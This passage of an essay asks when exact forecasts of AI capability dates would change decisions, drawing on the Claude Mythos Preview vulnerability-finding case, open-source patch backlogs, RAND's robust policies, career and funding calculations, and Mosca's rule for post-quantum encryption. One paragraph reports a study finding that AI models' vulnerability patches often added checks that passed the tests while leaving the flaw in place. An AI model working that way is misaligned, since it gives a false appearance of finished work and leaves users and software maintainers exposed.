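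An alarming forecast could also do harm. In *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency*, Seifert recalls someone who wanted him to tell diplomats that humanity could be over in two or three years. He objected that policymakers do not all react alike and that pressuring a diverse group can backfire. He recommends being useful to them instead. If the forecast lowered the ministry's chance of acting from 10% to 5%, the average loss would be 24. Brundage and Seifert disagree about how officials respond to pressure, and a more accurate forecast would not resolve that disagreement.

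Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that his company could see where AI was heading and strongly suspected that it would reshape the whole policy landscape within a few years. Most policymakers and companies were hard to convince, because AI at the time looked more like the latest consumer app. Even willing policymakers would have struggled to design the right policies, since Anthropic did not know exactly what form AI's effects would take. A believable date might have won policymakers' attention, but they would still have needed to know what to prepare for.

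Brundage soon tried to create urgency himself. In December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model, he argued in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that AI better than people at nearly every mental task was almost certain to arrive within a few years. He wrote that by the end of 2025, the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation and far more technical expertise in government, companies needed a much better safety culture, and countries needed to make progress in talks on military AI. The year ended without a comprehensive federal law, although California and New York had passed narrower ones. One article could hardly have changed that, so its failure is weak evidence against trying to create urgency. Brundage had already worried that forecasting might become very rigorous while policy stayed slow.

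### Who knew that Claude Mythos Preview was coming

The public record is fuller for cybersecurity. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

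Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It called the effort Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million of free use. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before other people had models this capable.

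Specialists had seen the general trend. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tracked AI models' cyber abilities since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes Mythos Preview as a step up from earlier models at a time when these abilities were already improving rapidly. Scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

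Defenders can learn from a trend of this kind that something is coming, but not when it will become dangerous. Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and link several of them into a complete break-in. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability a "step-change" over earlier models. Anthropic's wording suggests that the size of the improvement surprised even the developer, though companies also have reasons to stress how new their models are.

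Public forecasts were even broader. OpenAI had written that it expected systems to "soon" do tasks that take a person days or weeks. METR's measurements later confirmed this, but the forecast was too vague to schedule safeguards around. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues judged that models had broad knowledge of sensitive fields such as cybersecurity but limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own.

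By February 2026, Anthropic had important evidence about AI capabilities that outsiders lacked, although Brundage had written in December 2024 that the leading companies had no secret insight and that the evidence was all in the open. Anthropic (2026) says it first scanned open-source software with an early version of Mythos Preview that February, about two months before the announcement. Several partners also had the model for some weeks before the public heard of it.

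Sarma and colleagues' judgment was less wrong than it may look. In April, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported AISI's finding that Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. But by late May, AISI had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. An exact date for "the ability to attack computer systems" would therefore have depended on which systems the forecaster meant.

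The private warning was also short-lived. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and also planned to give it only to selected companies. OpenAI had run an access programme for trusted security users since February and expanded it soon after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding, who modelled how a warning can spur a rival, notes that we cannot tell from public records whether this warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

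### Whether defenders lacked warning or people to make repairs

If a lack of warning had been the main problem, access to the model should have led quickly to repairs, and at some organisations it did. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the model's predecessor. Anthropic reported these figures in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its 22 May update on the project's first weeks.

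Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. The table compares the counts from late May with those that Anthropic (2026) published in November. Openwall (2026) copied some of the May counts from Anthropic's website at the time.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average increase per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 640 |
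| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 150 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |

The first row is only roughly comparable, because the November count includes flaws found by other Claude models, but the gap between the rows is large. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to deal with the reports still open in November, even if no more arrived.

Timing partly explains the low number of patches. Software developers usually allow 90 days between finding a flaw and publishing it, and many of the November reports were more recent than that. But the reports sent by 22 May were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from those 1,596 reports, about 60% of the reported flaws would still have had no known patch. Some reports needed no patch because they were mistaken or repeated another, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw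 without announcing it.

The delays begin before a maintainer sees a report. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% as real, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of the reviewed flaws on to maintainers. It had sent them another 3,225 without that review. In May, several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

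Outside critics judged the project more harshly. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck also reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service.

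KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked VulnCheck's analysis against Anthropic's own figures and found some of the criticism justified and some based on a misreading. It also points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, so their count misses repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own software.

Organisations that employ people to fix their own code seem to have patched flaws much faster. Anthropic reported in May that businesses had used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model available to paying customers, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week for the open-source reports. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to change their own code at once, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The flaws may also have been easier to fix.

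AI may not remove the shortage of people soon. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models repair six serious, complicated flaws under a range of conditions. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without breaking something else. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Six difficult flaws don't represent everyday repairs, but flaws like these matter most to attackers.

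If open-source maintainers had known six months ahead that a model like Mythos Preview would arrive in April 2026, they could, with funding, have recruited help, agreed on how to sort reports and made updates easier to install. They still could not have repaired flaws that nobody had found yet. If these preparations had doubled their rate of repair, they would have patched about 1,060 flaws between late May and November instead of 532, while Anthropic sent them about 3,500 new reports.

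An exact date would therefore have been most useful to organisations with money and staff they could redirect, and much less useful to volunteers who had neither. The same money would have helped the volunteers with or without a forecast. In May, Anthropic advised everyone to release and install patches faster, require more than a password to log in, and keep detailed records of network activity, and it acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

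### Safeguards when a model reached a danger level

Laboratories are supposed to have fewer problems of this kind, because their safety frameworks call for preparing safeguards before a capability arrives. Anthropic managed this with Claude Opus 4, having protections ready before it knew whether the model needed them.

Mythos Preview arrived without adequate safeguards. Anthropic tested it under the Responsible Scaling Policy and described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6. In April the company wrote that it still had to develop ways to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it planned to try these on a less dangerous model. In late May it said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models.

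Testing was enough here for Anthropic to recognise the danger and hold the model back, as a framework requires. Earlier warning would mainly have shortened the delay. If the safeguards took nine months to build, a forecast nine months ahead could have let Anthropic release the model to everyone, including defenders, in April. This assumes that the company knew how to build them. Cyber safeguards are difficult to design because a defender testing a system often asks for the same things as an attacker. Anthropic has responded by checking who is asking. In October 2026 it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer blocked requests for those who qualify.

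Public safety also depended on other companies. Anthropic expected many of them to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. It could have predicted its own model's abilities perfectly and still not known when the first of these companies would release such a model without safeguards, which was the date that mattered to the defenders.

A forecast contributed to one formal decision, Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for the pace of AI progress. Anthropic would have made the declaration later if it had waited for its tests to settle the question. The decision shows that foresight can trigger a safety framework, although declaring a threshold met is easier than changing a release date.

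### Why milestones have rarely changed policy

Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems passed professional examinations, reached top scores on tests designed to stay difficult for years and gained users extremely quickly, yet government policy "did not change dramatically in response to any single capability milestone". They suggest this is partly because people find it hard to define a threshold in advance, disagree about its importance when a model reaches it, and can't choose the right response without knowing the circumstances. They therefore advise against "trip wires" that would automatically trigger a fixed response.

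If they are right, a government that had known the exact date of each milestone might have done much the same. A minister who knew the month in which AI would pass a bar examination would still not have known whether lawyers, courts or anyone else needed a new law. But they made that observation before Mythos Preview, and milestones may also affect policy gradually, with ten of them together changing what legislators consider reasonable even if none changes a law on its own.

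Calls for action grew stronger later in 2026. In September Amodei advocated "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. Critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow, warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

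Pacing changes when a capability arrives, and a prediction would help developers plan it. If safeguards need nine months and a capability is six months away, developers have to delay the capability by three months. Without a reliable date, they have to either slow down for longer or accept more risk. But knowing the date would not create the tools the letter asks for or reassure a company that its rivals will slow down too. A government that cannot yet check how fast companies are moving could do little with an exact forecast.

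It is hard to tell how much foresight contributed to these calls. The leaders who made them had expected powerful AI for years, and for most of that time their companies competed to build it. They may have changed their position because their forecasts became more alarming, because the public became more alarmed, or because they all now faced the same risk. OpenAI calls for action based on a forecast that gives no date. It describes the present as a closing window in which policymakers can set up lasting safeguards before AI capabilities get ahead of them.

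### The dispute over paying for forecasts

Nobody can tell from these histories what foresight was worth, because the events can't be rerun without it. If Anthropic had not scanned open-source software starting in February, maintainers might have found the worst flaws in time by other means, or criminals might have found them first. The histories also cover only cases that somebody chose to publish. If a laboratory quietly postponed a model because of a forecast, or ignored an accurate warning and was lucky, there would be little public record of it.

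Donors face the same problem when deciding whether to fund forecasting. In 2026, critics argued that the field had not shown that its work improved decisions. They did not think it was enough to report that a forecast had informed a policy or someone's career choice, because the change might have been for the worse.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute agreed with that standard but replied that much of the evidence was confidential. The institute had informed AI companies' policies on responding to growing capabilities and advised senior American national security officials, the chief executive said, but could share few details. It had shown some of them to its funders so they could judge the value, but outsiders largely cannot check these claims.

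In an earlier forecasting tournament, the institute's participants predicted that AI would reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but that this progress would do little to settle disagreements about AI's impact. These predictions helped persuade the large donor Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and its public invitation cites the work. The forecast therefore affected a funding decision, but we would still need evidence that the new benchmarks improved anyone else's decisions.

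The chief executive also conceded that the institute's influence was far from what he had hoped. Both experts and superforecasters had often underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, so anyone who planned around their dates would often have prepared too late. He still thought it useful to document such errors so that governments know whose forecasts to trust. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 older predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts.

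He compared forecasting to the work of think tanks and public data projects, whose benefits are also spread widely and hard to trace. Governments and donors spend billions of dollars on AI policy, so he thought it reasonable to spend a very small share of that on clearer expectations. The comparison is a reason to accept weaker evidence of benefit, but it doesn't show that forecasting improves decisions, since think tanks may not improve them either. In his experience, decision-makers got the most from conditional forecasts, which start from a choice somebody has to make. For example, a conditional forecast might estimate how much different safeguards would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

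He also expected AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper soon. Price would then matter less to donors, and they would have more reason to find out whether anyone uses the forecasts. They could ask officials to write down their plans before and after reading a forecast, if the officials agreed to let both versions be published.

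## Which decisions depend on the date and which do not

A forecast of when an AI capability will arrive would probably change only some of officials' plans. A decision is date-sensitive if its best option differs across the plausible arrival dates. Other decisions have a robust action, which does well whichever of those dates is right, so a perfect prediction would improve them little or not at all. Sorting decisions this way is much easier than predicting a date, so governments and laboratories can do it first.

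### How RAND sorts policies

Sarma and colleagues distinguish investments that are worth making on any timeline from strategies that make sense only on some. For a government, the investments worth making on any timeline are technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking trends and forums for international coordination. For a laboratory, they include safety research. These would stay useful even if powerful AI came from an approach very different from today's. Timing does matter for strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense only if powerful AI is coming soon, and for a wait-and-see policy on jobs, which makes sense only if it isn't.

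They also match each kind of policy to the evidence that should prompt it. Governments should base security measures on the capabilities models have demonstrated, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it yet. They therefore need access to models before release, and should plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines. They can adjust help for workers in response to job losses and falling wages. Support for research, training and computing infrastructure should continue whatever the forecasts, since these investments take years to produce results and are costly to stop and restart repeatedly.

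Waiting for evidence works only if the response is quicker than the harm. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare for job losses in advance, because retraining programmes, portable benefits and money for unemployment insurance take years of legislation and administration. Suppose a retraining system takes four years to set up, and mass layoffs follow two years after the first clear signs. If the government waits for those signs, workers go without help for two years. It can avoid this by building the system now and opening it when layoffs begin, in which case it needs a forecast only if keeping the system idle is expensive.

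Early preparation has other drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature regulation can favour large companies over start-ups, discourage open-source development and obstruct defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the research that never happened as a result. They add that people could justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. The argument for preparing early is therefore much stronger for a testing centre than for a broad ban.

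Even a robust investment has to be ready in time. Some leaders of AI laboratories expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready by then. A testing centre that takes three years to build would be useful if the critical date were 2035 but not if it were 2028. A government that knew the date was 2028 might do better to lend staff to an existing testing organisation. A government that didn't know the date could build the centre and lend staff, if it could afford both.

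Sarma and colleagues go further in a footnote, calling the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 "of limited operational consequence". That seems right for a government deciding whether to take AI seriously, but a safeguard or a law that isn't ready in 2027 could be ready by 2030. The United States will also have a new president in January 2029, so an American official might plan quite differently for the two dates.

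Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting is useful even if the best strategy is to stay adaptable, because it helps people adapt. It can reduce the risk of surprise, and help planners decide when to revisit a policy that assumed a particular timeline and which investments are robust. For example, they think planners should revise their assumptions about longer timelines once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, models would go from one-week tasks to two-week tasks in under four months, so planners may soon have to revise those assumptions.

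### The case that dates rarely matter

In 2022, before he came to value forecasts as a way to persuade people, Brundage argued more broadly that developers and governments should take certain actions as fast as possible on any reasonable timeline. These included improving norms for publishing research, assessing risks more rigorously, holding dialogue between developers, regulating seriously, doing basic safety research, and getting competent people into companies and government. Much of this would also help with the AI systems that already existed. He accepted that people should act differently if AGI is one year away than if it is a hundred years away, but thought differences within a more reasonable range seldom mattered.

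Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, may have a sharper threshold at which the date changes the decision. johnswentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, estimated that researchers would need at most about 18 months to implement, test and deploy their best existing idea. If AI takes off later than that, they should spend their time now on better foundations, whether they have ten years or a hundred. When recruiting, a research group should hire people who can contribute immediately if it has less than about five years, but it can train a brilliant beginner if it has longer.

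In 2022 most forecasters were confident that AI would not take off within 18 months, so they were on the same side of the first boundary. That is now less clear. A 2026 forecast gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. If this automation is roughly the event that matters, the five-year boundary for recruitment now falls near the middle of the plausible range. Under the same rule, dates now matter to many research groups, although they didn't matter to most in 2022.

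The head of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, argued in 2025 that people who change plans with each new forecast have probably chosen a plan that is too fragile. She had seen people abandon projects that might peak in 2029, then spend months looking for quicker ones that turned out to be worse. A project can do good in every year before AI arrives, and there is a 50% chance that AI will arrive after the median forecast date, but these people seemed to think a project was worthless unless they finished it by that date.

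Her proposal doesn't depend on the exact date if the danger is already too close, as she believes. People who think a pause would have major downsides, or that the danger may be decades away, have more reason to want a predicted date. One critic replied that many influential people are not yet convinced that powerful AI is coming soon, and that well-supported forecasts have helped to change this.

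### Choices that do change with the date

Brundage had said that realistic examples of date-sensitive policies would change his mind, and readers of his post offered several. One reader suggested purchases that would use up a donor's budget, such as funding a preferred laboratory or buying huge numbers of chips. When a purchase pays off only if AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the chance of that doubles what the donor should be willing to pay. Brundage replied that such a purchase might also make sense on longer timelines, because it could help shape norms and policy, but that he would mention it as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the post.

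In a hypothetical case, a donor could spend $3 billion on chips that would do $10 billion of good if AGI arrived before they became obsolete, and none otherwise. The donor should buy them if the chance that AGI arrives in time is above 30%. At exactly 30%, a perfect prediction would be worth $2.1 billion, because the donor would save the $3 billion in the 70% of cases where the chips would be useless. The donor would need to know only whether AGI will arrive within the life of the chips, perhaps five years, so whether it arrives in 30 years or 100 would not affect the purchase.

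Dates also matter for projects that take a long time to produce results. The same reader noted that a technology that needs 30 years to have an effect is less than half as important if the median date for AGI is 20 years away, since AGI will probably come first. This assumes that AGI would make the technology useless, which is plausible for a slow medical project but less so for a law that governs AI.

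A safety researcher told Brundage that the date would change which problems he worked on. With five years left, he would scale up the most promising existing methods, whatever their faults. With ten, he would look for new concepts, and with 20 he would spend more time mentoring people and building the field. He guessed that between a quarter and half of AI safety researchers would also find better timelines useful. He cared roughly about the ratio between dates, so the difference between five and ten years mattered to him, but the difference between 20 and 25 did not.

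The date also helps researchers predict what kind of AI they will have to make safe. AI that arrives within ten years will probably resemble today's models, while later AI may use a different design, on which some current safety methods would fail. In the discussion of his post, johnswentworth agreed that the design matters but thought researchers should forecast it directly. The two forecasts are connected, however. If the world lost the ability to make chips, AI would arrive later, and researchers would have more time to invent a new design first.

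People who can't get an exact date can still plan for a wide range of dates. In 2026 a philosopher who studies existential risk put his median for AI that transforms the world at 2038, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years away. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he saw a one-in-five chance that such AI would come sooner, so a new book would keep about 80% of its expected value. He guessed that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after taking AI into account.

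How much an exact date would help this author depends on what else he could do. Suppose the book is worth 100 if it appears in time and nothing if it doesn't, while a quicker project is worth 50 either way. If the book has an 80% chance of appearing in time, it is worth 80 on average, so he should write it. With a perfect prediction, he would switch to the quicker project one time in five, and his average would rise by 10, to 90. If the quicker project were worth only 10, the prediction would add 2.

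A career calculation from the same year shows that the answer can depend on what people count. Someone could start a policy job in January 2027, or first take a two-year master's degree that makes each later year of work 40% more effective until the end of 2036. A simple calculation assumes that AI arrives at the end of 2033 and counts only the years of work before then. A more detailed one counts the important decisions about AI, and assumes that 15% of them fall before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The table applies these figures up to 2036, after which the degree makes no difference.

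| What counts | Start work now | Take the degree first |
|---|---|---|
| Years of work before the end of 2033 | 7 | 7 |
| Important decisions, all counted equally | 60 | 63 |
| Important decisions, with those before 2029 counted three times | 90 | 63 |

The last row reflects the argument that one person can achieve more while few others are working on the problem. The factor of three is a rough adaptation of survey answers to a slightly different question. The choice depends heavily on this factor, because starting work is better once early decisions count more than 1.2 times as much as later ones. Knowing exactly when the important decisions would fall would make the choice easy, but a person who knew only when a capability would appear would still have to estimate when those decisions would fall.

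Forethought found that the timeline on which people can do the most good depends on their problem and their resources. Its rough estimates suggest that people can do the most to reduce the risk of an AI takeover on timelines of two to ten years. Researchers who can start at once may achieve the most at the shorter end of that range, and funders at the longer end, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly. For other problems, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, people seem able to do the most on timelines of more than ten years.

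These estimates include the value of the future that people would be protecting. Forethought thinks that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI research became fully automated in 2035 instead of 2027, partly because a slower transition makes an extreme concentration of power less likely. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. These figures depend heavily on political judgments, such as how harmful it would be for authoritarian governments to gain more influence.

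Some choices depend on whether AI research will be automated by 2027 or not until 2035. Investing in today's leading AI companies looks best if the date is 2027, since other companies may have overtaken them by 2035. Outreach to school pupils and support for early-career politicians need the extra years. A funder choosing among these options could gain a lot from knowing the exact date, while one who pays only for general safety research would gain much less.

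### Replacing encryption before someone can break it

For encryption, one can calculate where the date starts to matter. Public-key cryptography, which lets computers agree on a secret key over an open network, protects much of the internet. A large enough quantum computer could break the versions in common use. Replacements called post-quantum cryptography exist, but organisations need years to install them. Meanwhile, an adversary can store encrypted messages until it can read them, a tactic security specialists call "harvest now, decrypt later".

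Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that organisations with long-lived secrets need to switch well before such a computer exists. Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* explains the rule named after him. An organisation should act now if

X + Y > Z

where X is the number of years its data must stay secret, Y is the number of years it needs to migrate to the new code, and Z is the number of years until someone can break the old one. The organisation sends its last message in the old code in year Y, and that message must stay secret until year X + Y.

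Here are three invented organisations that think the old code will fall somewhere between 8 and 20 years from now.

| Organisation | Years of secrecy (X) | Years to migrate (Y) | X + Y | If the code falls in 8 years | If it falls in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 1 | 2 | 3 | Can wait 5 years | Can wait 17 years |
| Bank | 7 | 5 | 12 | Start now | Can wait 8 years |
| Hospital | 30 | 5 | 35 | Start now | Start now |

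The hospital should start now whatever the date is, and the shop can safely wait several years. Only the bank's decision today depends on the date, because its total of 12 years falls within the plausible range.

The bank's costs show that its decision depends on the date only within a narrow range. Suppose it can start now or in three years, and starting now costs $6 million more because the tools will get cheaper. The bank loses $10 million for each year's worth of messages that an adversary reads while they are still sensitive. The table gives the total costs in millions of dollars, excluding losses from messages the bank has already sent.

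| Years until the code falls | Start now | Start in three years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56 | 80 | Start now |
| 10 | 26 | 50 | Start now |
| 12 | 6 | 30 | Start now |
| 14 | 6 | 10 | Start now |
| 15 | 6 | 0 | Wait |
| 25 | 6 | 0 | Wait |

The choice changes at about 14.4 years, slightly later than Mosca's 12 years because the bank is considering a three-year delay. If the bank knows the code will be broken 5 to 14 years from now, or 15 to 25, an exact date is worth nothing for this choice. But if 13 and 16 years are equally likely, the bank should start now. A perfect prediction would then save it $3 million on average, even though the two dates are only three years apart, because the bank could wait if the date were 16 years away.

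In April 2015 Mosca put the chance that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key cryptography at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. If 2026 ends without such a break, his estimates imply that the chance by 2031 falls from 50% to about 42%. That would hardly change the plans of an organisation if the time it needs to migrate, plus the time its data must then stay secure, extends to 2031.

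According to *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, a law firm's summary, an executive order of June 2026 gave American agencies until the end of 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, and until the end of 2031 to protect digital signatures. The earlier target was 2035 (The Hacker News, 2026). Suppose an agency meets the 2030 deadline but, on the last day, uses the old encryption to send a message that must stay secret for ten years. Anyone who can break that encryption before the end of 2040 will be able to read the message while it still needs to be secret. The agency should therefore hurry whether the encryption will be broken in 2032 or in 2039.

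Migration can also take longer than planned. Geller reported in *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds* (2026) that American auditors had found the government behind. A longer migration raises Y, so more agencies should start immediately, whatever they think about the date.

In November 2026 Anthropic published an attack, found by one of its AI models, on the mathematics behind the replacements. Two of the main American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack needs a large quantum computer and exploits the special structure of these lattices. If designers enlarged each structured component, security against such a computer would grow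 much more slowly than experts had believed.

The standards keep those components at a fixed size and use more of them for greater security. Against the current standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which already needed far more than anyone has. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The Cryptography Incident Review Group expects the attack to improve, but nobody knows whether it will ever threaten the standards in practice.

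The group still recommended continuing the move to the new codes, because a quantum computer could break the old ones with far less effort. It also encouraged organisations to combine codes that rely on different mathematics. An adversary then has to break both, so Z becomes the later of the dates on which each code can be broken. The group also advised designing systems so that engineers can replace a code quickly, which reduces Y. If the bank could migrate in one year instead of five, its X + Y would fall from 12 to 8, giving it four more years to wait for better evidence.

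On 2 December American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their migration to post-quantum cryptography immediately (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA did not say which cryptographic systems were affected (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026). Eight technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, supported the guidance (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026).

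The American standards agency, NIST (2026), said the next day that it remained confident in its new standards and that organisations should "aggressively accelerate" the switch, starting with high-risk systems. Geller reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but also advised businesses to move quickly. People could agree on switching quickly without agreeing on when the old encryption will be broken.

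The British advice fits Mosca's rule especially well. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who wanted organisations with sensitive data or complex technology to speed up, and most others to take "a measured approach". The first group has a large X or Y, so it should act now for almost any date on which a code-breaking quantum computer might arrive. The choice of code for new equipment is also urgent, because the equipment may use it for years. From 1 January 2027, new American national security systems must use quantum-resistant codes.

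Dates still matter for setting deadlines, and NIST said projections urgently need re-evaluating now that AI is producing ever more capable analytic tools. But the people who choose the standards would gain most from knowing which mathematical problems AI will be able to solve, and how efficiently, because that could change which codes they approve.

### Eight decisions compared

The table applies these tests to eight decisions. Reasoning marked "Inference" is based on the examples and arguments above but goes beyond what the named sources state.

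| Decision | Would an exact date change the choice? | What decides it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | Rarely for basic protection, sometimes for very costly measures | Basic protection is the best option at every plausible date | Sarma and colleagues on planning for short timelines; the rest is inference |
| Releasing a finished model | Rarely, if tests are reliable | Tests show what the model can do, but a date helps if safeguards take a long time to build | Sarma and colleagues on demonstrated capabilities; inference on safeguards |
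| Pausing development | Often, especially when to start and for how long | Whether the expected damage exceeds the cost of the pause; people who think the danger is already too close would pause anyway | Inference; the head of PauseAI US considers a pause robust |
| Building the capacity to test AI | Rarely | Useful at every plausible date, unless AI arrives before it is ready | Sarma and colleagues |
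| Replacing encryption | Only near the boundary | Whether X + Y exceeds Z | Mosca's rule; the worked costs are inference |
| Retraining workers | Rarely for preparing a programme or for opening it | Setting it up takes years, and visible job losses show when to open it | Sarma and colleagues; inference on the cost of idle capacity |
| Choosing a research agenda | Yes, if AI may arrive within about ten years | Whether the research can pay off in time | johnswentworth on the 18-month boundary; a safety researcher's account of five, ten and 20 years |
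| Buying large amounts of computing power | Yes | Whether AI arrives before the chips become obsolete, and whether the chance of that justifies the price | A reader's reply to Brundage; the worked costs are inference |
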